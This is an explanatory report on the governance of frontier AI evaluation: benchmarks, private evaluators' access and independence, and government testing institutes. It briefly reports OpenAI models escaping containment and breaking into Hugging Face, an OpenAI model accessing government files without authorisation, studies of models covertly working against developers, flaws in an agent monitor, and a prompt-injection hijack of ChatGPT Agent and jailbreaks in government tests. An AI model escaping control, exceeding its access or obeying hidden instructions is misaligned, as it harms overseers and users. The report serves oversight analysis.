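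Replacing benchmark questions that models have mastered gets more expensive each time, because fewer people can write harder ones. A frontier developer can pay those people and test draft questions on its unreleased models to see which are still hard. It also knows how customers use its products. OpenAI used these advantages in 2025 to build HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and marking criteria written by 262 doctors, and GDPval, which covers office tasks from 44 occupations. In 2024, it had published SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an academic programming test, which much of the industry adopted. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the remaining failures came from faulty tests.

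A company's own benchmark can favor a competitor. OpenAI's first published results for GDPval ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 above every OpenAI model. But the developer still decides what to measure and when to publish, and it can withhold an unflattering test without outsiders knowing the test exists. Grading can also introduce bias. HealthBench uses an OpenAI model to apply the doctors' criteria, and a model may give higher scores to answers written in its own style. Google DeepMind addressed this in FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, by averaging scores from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also kept about half of the questions private, and any company could adopt both precautions at little expense.

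### Public money for benchmarks

Esposito and Zhang prefer sustained public or "quasi-public" funding. They argue that a good benchmark benefits customers, researchers and regulators who never pay for it, so a private producer spends too little. In an invented example, spending *x* million dollars on a benchmark is worth a total of 2√*x* million dollars to everyone who relies on it. Each additional dollar then adds 1/√*x* dollars of value, so the best level of spending for society is $1 million, where an additional dollar adds exactly one dollar of value. A producer that captures only 30% of the value gains 0.3/√*x* dollars from each additional dollar, so it stops at $90,000.

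The basic argument is sound, and Epoch AI's search for funders is consistent with it. But the argument omits a reason for developers to pay more, since a hard test also helps them improve their own models. Esposito and Zhang take their evidence on the cost of experts from micro1, a company that supplies experts through its platform and would gain from more spending on them. Their claim that experts are scarce is still plausible.

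Public funding would address the problems at FrontierMath because no developer would own the questions or see them before its rivals, and no contract would let a company decide when the public learned of its role. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live questions secret while publishing the procedures, including how the benchmark is built and governed. FrontierMath initially did nearly the opposite, giving OpenAI access to most of the questions without disclosing the arrangement to the public.

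Public funding would do less about Arena's problems. Singh and colleagues' data ends in April 2025, the month Arena became a company and five months before it sold its first evaluation. The leaderboard was still an academic project when Meta tested its 27 model versions. A public body that allowed unlimited private tests would produce the same inflated scores, so the limits on testing and the fresh votes matter more than who pays. Companies would also still choose which results to put in a launch announcement, unless the body published all of them itself.

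Funding can't fully keep benchmarks ahead of the models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Nobody had found proofs for models to memorise, so the problems seemed a good way to avoid leaked solutions. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems at once and made the solutions available for later models to train on.

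Running a test can also expose its secret questions. To test a closed model, an outsider normally sends the questions to the company's servers, where the company can keep them. A publicly funded tester would need the developer to agree not to keep the questions, or to let it run the model on the tester's own machines. Government institutes and private evaluators under contract negotiate over the same kind of access.

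## Payment, access and publication rights of private evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into the AI model distributor Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had two days on site at first, and six days in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They couldn't read all the material in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

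METR and other private evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so they work under agreements that set what they may see, who pays, what they may publish and how long the work lasts. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early tests with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing power but made no formal commitment to continue. By February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models for a trial assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

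### The agreements of autumn 2026

The leading developers promised evaluators more access after the Hugging Face incident. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic also announced in September that it would embed staff from the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October, it added employee-like access for METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. The table combines the companies' terms with details from the evaluators and the press.

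| Developer and evaluator | The work | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six staff assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve it |
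| Anthropic, Accenture | Tests of models and safeguards | Less access than METR | More limited rights than METR's |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months on whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI, METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, at first | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
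| OpenAI, Transluce | Six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access", in Goodfire's words | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

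METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Even METR normally can't see how Anthropic's models are designed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic restricts this information because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Presumably for the same reason, the six METR evaluators don't share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

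OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

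How much this matters depends on what the evaluator is investigating. To find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developers, Apollo needs training records and saved copies of the model more than office conversations. An evaluator would need those conversations to find out whether managers ignored a warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

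Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, which can't choose or dismiss their examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks, and the broader assessment planned for early 2027 is only an intention. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the EU Code already requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But a developer that must give evaluators access can still replace one it finds difficult.

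### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Evaluation reports*. CNBC (2026) reported that it also took none for the Hugging Face investigation. Donations fund METR, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

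Donations to METR have grown quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so METR's annual income has probably grown less than these figures suggest. It still employs fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it evaluates have thousands.

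Transluce is doing its pilot with OpenAI without a fee, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and office space. Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic directly pays Accenture for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic said direct payment was necessary because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding evaluators. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

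By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. A fee that would sustain a start-up makes little difference to Accenture, which has thousands of other clients. However, Accenture also sells AI consulting, so it may want a good relationship with Anthropic.

An evaluator may stand to gain more from being bought by a developer than from its assessment fee. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it, regardless of what the company charges for an assessment.

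### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator's right to publish its conclusions is less useful if the developer can redact the supporting evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The agreement for this work, which was separate from the one for the six embedded staff, let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

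Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, though outsiders can't judge how well it applies to a particular redaction. METR was at least able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

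Some earlier terms were stricter. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so a reader of such a summary can't tell how much was cut.

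Under the November agreements, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. But it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds a serious problem in one of these models, the committee will learn of it, but the public won't unless OpenAI agrees to disclose it.

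Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI's employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but it works badly for things that leave no record, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore a warning.

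A developer can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include an opportunity to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers commonly allow this because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's risk assessment was wrong, since outsiders can't exploit that in the same way and customers may want to know at once.

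### The dismissals at OpenAI

CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". All three had worked on safety, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

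Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It announced those contracts the following month.

The two accounts could both be true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information it needs, and the company can then truthfully say that it dismissed the employee for breaking the rule. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair, because it is not public what the employees shared, whether OpenAI had authorised it, or whether OpenAI treats similar breaches the same way when no evaluator is involved.

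If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Whoever is right, employees who have just seen three colleagues dismissed are less likely to contact Apollo, and Apollo cannot count those who decided not to.

### When an evaluator gains by softening a finding

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will dry up. A simple condition captures the worry. Let *V* be the value of the future work or access that a frank report would cost the evaluator, *q* the chance that outsiders discover a softened report, and *L* what the evaluator would lose in reputation if they did. The evaluator has a reason to soften its finding when

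*V* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose a frank report would cost an evaluator a $2 million contract, but the evaluator would lose $15 million in other work if outsiders discovered that it had softened the report. If it estimates the chance of discovery at 10%, the expected loss from softening is $1.5 million, which is less than the value of the contract, so it has a financial reason to soften the report. At 20%, the expected loss is $3 million, and the frank report becomes the better financial choice. The break-even chance of discovery is 2/15, or about 13%.

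An evaluator that charges nothing can face the same problem. Suppose donors give it $10 million a year, $3 million of which depends on its access to a leading developer. If a frank report would end that access, *V* is $3 million, which is more than the paid evaluator stood to lose. Its researchers may also want access because they can't study the most capable models anywhere else, and some may hope to work for the developer. OpenAI's protocols address the last point with conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

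A nonprofit may also have more to lose if its dishonesty is exposed. METR's donors largely pay for judgement they can trust, so a dishonest report could endanger far more than one developer's share of its income. With a 10% chance of discovery, the unpaid evaluator in the example would be better off honest if exposure cost it more than $30 million.

Redactions lower *q* because readers who can't see the evidence are less likely to notice that a conclusion is milder than the evidence supports. A second evaluator with the same access, or a board committee that reads the full report, raises *q* again. *V* depends on how the developer reacts to bad news. If the paid evaluator would lose its contract only half the time after a frank report, its *V* falls to $1 million and it has no reason to soften its conclusions.

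METR's experience so far suggests that its *V* may be fairly small. METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI signed another agreement with METR less than a month after they published their findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic when it published this review. But METR is the best-known evaluator and a developer would attract attention by dropping it, so a smaller evaluator can't count on the same treatment.

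The condition also doesn't cover how developers select evaluators. A developer that invites evaluators whose methods or opinions it likes can get milder reports even if no one softens the wording. A narrow scope can have a similar effect, because an honest evaluator who studies one training run will report only on that run.

### Credit ratings and pollution audits

Credit rating agencies had a version of this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that issued bonds also paid for the ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a model of the problem. An agency privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad and offers the issuer a rating, which the issuer pays for only if it publishes it. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others allow for the agency's incentives. The agency inflates its rating when the fee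 is larger than what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation, which is the same condition as above with the fee as *V*. Inflation is worse in booms, when more investors take ratings at face value and failures are less likely to expose a bad rating.

Competition between agencies can make matters worse in the model, because an issuer can shop for a favourable rating. In an invented example, two honest agencies each mistakenly approve a bad investment 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the issuer has a 36% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.8²), and it can publish only the favourable rating. Bolton and his co-authors find that the remedy is to make issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating, and to publish every rating automatically.

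The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often agencies lie, but it suggests which terms of an AI evaluator's contract matter most. METR's right to publish without Anthropic's approval serves the same purpose as automatic disclosure. Anthropic's lowest tier lacks this protection, because the company must approve SecureBio's findings before publication, much as an issuer decides whether to publish a rating. The growing number of evaluators could help with the shortage of skilled people, but the model suggests that a developer able to withhold results could also shop among them for favorable ones.

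The best experimental evidence on who should pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

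Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. In response, factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

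The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. Random assignment lowered *V* by removing the threat of losing a client, and repeat measurements raised *q*. METR's refusal of fees addresses only part of the problem, because the developer still decides whether to invite it back. The pooled funding that Anthropic favours would be closer to the Gujarat system if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

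Repeat checks will be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can put a second probe in a chimney and compare two numbers. A second team could rerun a fixed test on a saved copy of a model, but much of what METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and two honest teams could disagree about it. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators to choose from, and AI still has only a few. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that current tests reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test, a problem that no payment system would solve.

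### Four levels of assurance

The frontier AI auditing proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 combines several of these remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People who moved between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. The proposal also calls for an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms.

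An audit would state how much confidence it supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages risk, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
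| AAL-3 | As for AAL-2, but with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all its internal AI agents. At the lowest level, an auditor might test the monitor on one system and accept the company's list of where it runs. At the next level, the auditor would also check that list against internal records and interviews with staff. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out that the company was hiding agents, and nobody yet knows how to do that at reasonable cost.

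On this scale, METR's embedded team at Anthropic seems to be working towards AAL-2, because it can examine company practices as well as models and doesn't have to wait for the company to select documents. OpenAI's assessments look closer to AAL-1, because each covers an agreed part of the company's work and OpenAI mostly decides which models, records and employees the assessors can reach.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. On 5 November 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report. METR's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low applied to the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

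## Government testing institutes that depend on company cooperation

A public testing institute without legal powers has to ask a company for its model, as a private evaluator does. Neither the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can order OpenAI to hand over a model. Government testers do have some advantages, since they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and a company that wants public contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

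### How a voluntary test works

The company and the institute first sign an agreement on access and confidentiality. Before a release, the company lets the institute's staff use the model, usually on the company's own servers. The staff look for dangerous capabilities and try to get round the safeguards until the test period ends. They then tell the company what they found, and the company usually decides whether to fix any problems, postpone the release or go ahead.

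Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, around the time of its Bletchley Park summit. The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and put more emphasis on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. The American institute also began in 2023 with "Safety" in its name, but the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

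CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Developers still choose whether to supply these versions, which help testers tell whether a model that refuses a request lacks dangerous knowledge or is only withholding it.

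In the best-documented case of a government test changing a product, OpenAI gave CAISI early access in 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI's staff continued testing it after release. They found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining these with hidden instructions that hijack the agent, an attacker could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and both OpenAI and NIST published accounts of the work that September. Anthropic said the same month that a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) found by British and American government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack.

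These cases are good evidence that cooperation helps testers find real problems. Through early access, CAISI's staff had learned how ChatGPT Agent worked, which an ordinary customer would have had to guess. But OpenAI already wanted its product to be secure, and the fix took only a day. A company might respond differently if the only remedy were to delay a release by several months.

### What the companies control

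A company can withhold a model from a government testing institute. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. In September 2026, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gave another explanation, reporting that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a US official called this the policy for every new frontier model and that a British official confirmed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the administration dropped the request in October.

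AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" allow it to test models that are jumps in capability across the industry. The Astra test supports his claim. But AISI's access depends on the companies' goodwill and, for American models, on the US government's tolerance. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request or would have done so anyway.

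The institutes also need staff who know how developers build large models, and most people who know this have worked for a developer. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. The hope of a job at a developer can make public testers lenient, as it can private evaluators, though these two careers are not evidence of lenient testing. Former employees are also more likely to know where a company's models fail.

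CAISI has had particular trouble keeping its leaders. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still acting director. The center's budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. This is relevant to the debate over whether an industry-run body should test alongside it.

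Companies can fill some of that gap. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, set up joint research teams and provide "a significant compute allocation". It also offered to contribute evaluations the government could use on other companies' models. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Public money would leave CAISI freer than donated computing power would. If the center has to run a dangerous-capability test thousands of times on a company's machines, the company's allocation limits how many tests it can run.

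Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain's AISI launched in 2025. The fund pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under control, so it creates less of a conflict of interest than a company paying for tests of its own model would. But AISI may still find it harder to criticise a company that contributes to its projects.

A company can also help write a government test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built it under a research agreement with the center. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a company partly owned by a developer helped design a test for that developer's competitors. The questions are private, and there is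 no sign that Meta influenced them. It would still be safer if someone with no stake in the results checked that Meta had no early access to the questions.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and banks with its ability to exploit software flaws. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that major AI companies, including Anthropic, worked directly with the White House on the order.

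The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other security and science officials. The other was a voluntary framework, designed with AI developers, under which a company can:

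- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order does not require companies to submit models, although The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* described it as doing so. The framework sets out what developers "would be able to" do, and another clause bars officials from reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or approval. Developers have no duty to notify the government that a powerful model exists, and they face no penalty for staying out. The 30 days run up to the model's release to selected partners, so general customers may wait longer.

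Companies therefore help to design the review but do not formally decide which models are covered. They may learn how their models scored, because the order requires officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". CAISI has a smaller role than its agreements with developers might suggest, because the order does not name it and the agencies in charge only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally helpful with biological weapons but poor at hacking would not qualify.

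Companies seem to have gained most on the length of the review. A May draft allowed 90 days. Several people in the industry told Gold that many companies wanted a shorter period, and BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. However, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the cut to a compromise inside the administration between security officials and opponents of regulation. Both explanations may be right, since the opponents of regulation wanted much the same thing as the companies.

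The length of a review limits how thoroughly testers can examine a model. Suppose they need 10 days to set up their tools and learn how the model behaves, and 4 days for each serious attempt to break its safeguards. They can make one attempt in 14 days, five in 30 days, and twenty in 90 days. The order sets a maximum length but no minimum, so a company could offer a week, which would end before the first attempt began. During a long review, however, rivals can release their own models, and the people who defend computer systems have to wait for a tool that could help them.

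### The reviews of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the government used export controls, a legal power separate from the voluntary order, to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

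Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. US officials and AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, officials had reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic told them its plans. Voluntary testing therefore gave Anthropic no assurance that the government would accept the release.

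The government's concern turned out to be based on a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests. Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

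The new filter is a clear case of government action changing a safeguard, but Amazon's researchers found the weakness. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's own account might have settled how serious the original flaw was. But Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after Trump signed the order. The public therefore had to rely on Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings.

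OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed in late June. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Decoder also describes a call in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Altman not to proceed until more agencies had agreed. The order allows companies and officials to choose partners together, but Mondaq points out that it sets no criteria for this. In a post quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

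Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety measures, called the approach "ad hoc, personalised, opaque, possibly lawless". He thought the government should be able to recall dangerous models, but through a fair and transparent process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also disliked the administration's case-by-case decisions, so they pressed it to codify a review process. A fixed process would help outsiders as well as the companies, though the companies would benefit most if they also helped write the criteria.

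The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explained in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but outsiders could not check what the reviewers had asked for. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned that the classified threshold would let the government widen or narrow the review without public notice.

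Some secrecy is necessary, as it is for benchmark questions, and publishing a list of hacking tasks would also show attackers what to try. Officials could still publish the names of the models they reviewed, how long each review took and whether the company changed anything as a result. The evidence so far suggests that the secrecy comes mainly from officials rather than companies, although a company with an unfavourable result also benefits from it.

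The reviews may not be fully voluntary in practice. TechTarget (2026) doubts that companies with federal contracts, or bidding for them, will feel free to refuse. Anthropic's experience gives developers another reason to cooperate. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if the company broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. Those commitments included earlier government access to future models.

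### What legal powers add

A public body can do some testing without the developer's consent. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in less than 12 hours of testing on each, they got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information useful for an attack. Anthropic pointed out that the office had run too few trials to compare the products, and the office agreed. Companies have no say over the timing or publication of such tests, but the method works only on released products with their existing safeguards in place.

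Unlike institutes that depend on company cooperation, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can do this to check whether the provider is complying with the law or to investigate serious risks, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model after a bad result, rather than leaving that decision to the company.

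The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are weaker before a model is released, which is when AISI and CAISI do much of their work. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that the Commission has no right to examine an unreleased model, while AISI may get to see the same model weeks before the Commission can, just by asking.

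Legal access also doesn't give the Commission the company's knowledge or its computers. CAISI needed to understand how ChatGPT Agent worked before it could find the product's flaws. A company under investigation can answer the Commission's exact questions without mentioning a weakness its engineers suspect. Testing a model on long tasks, or retraining a copy to see what it can do without safeguards, takes expensive hardware. The largest models are hard to run outside the systems of the developer or its cloud suppliers. The independent experts may also come from the small group of evaluators who already depend on developers for access.

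Compulsion and cooperation can work together, though. A company has more reason to volunteer information if a regulator could demand it anyway. Anthropic expanded its offer to US testers after export controls had taken its best models off the market. But a company may tell testers less if that information can lead to a fine.

Australia will face that problem if it carries out its November 2026 plan for a regulator backed by its AI safety institute. Two months earlier, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Keeping the two bodies separate could let the institute's staff work closely with developers while the regulator handles penalties. For this to work, the government would have to decide which of the institute's findings the regulator may use against a company that shared its model voluntarily.

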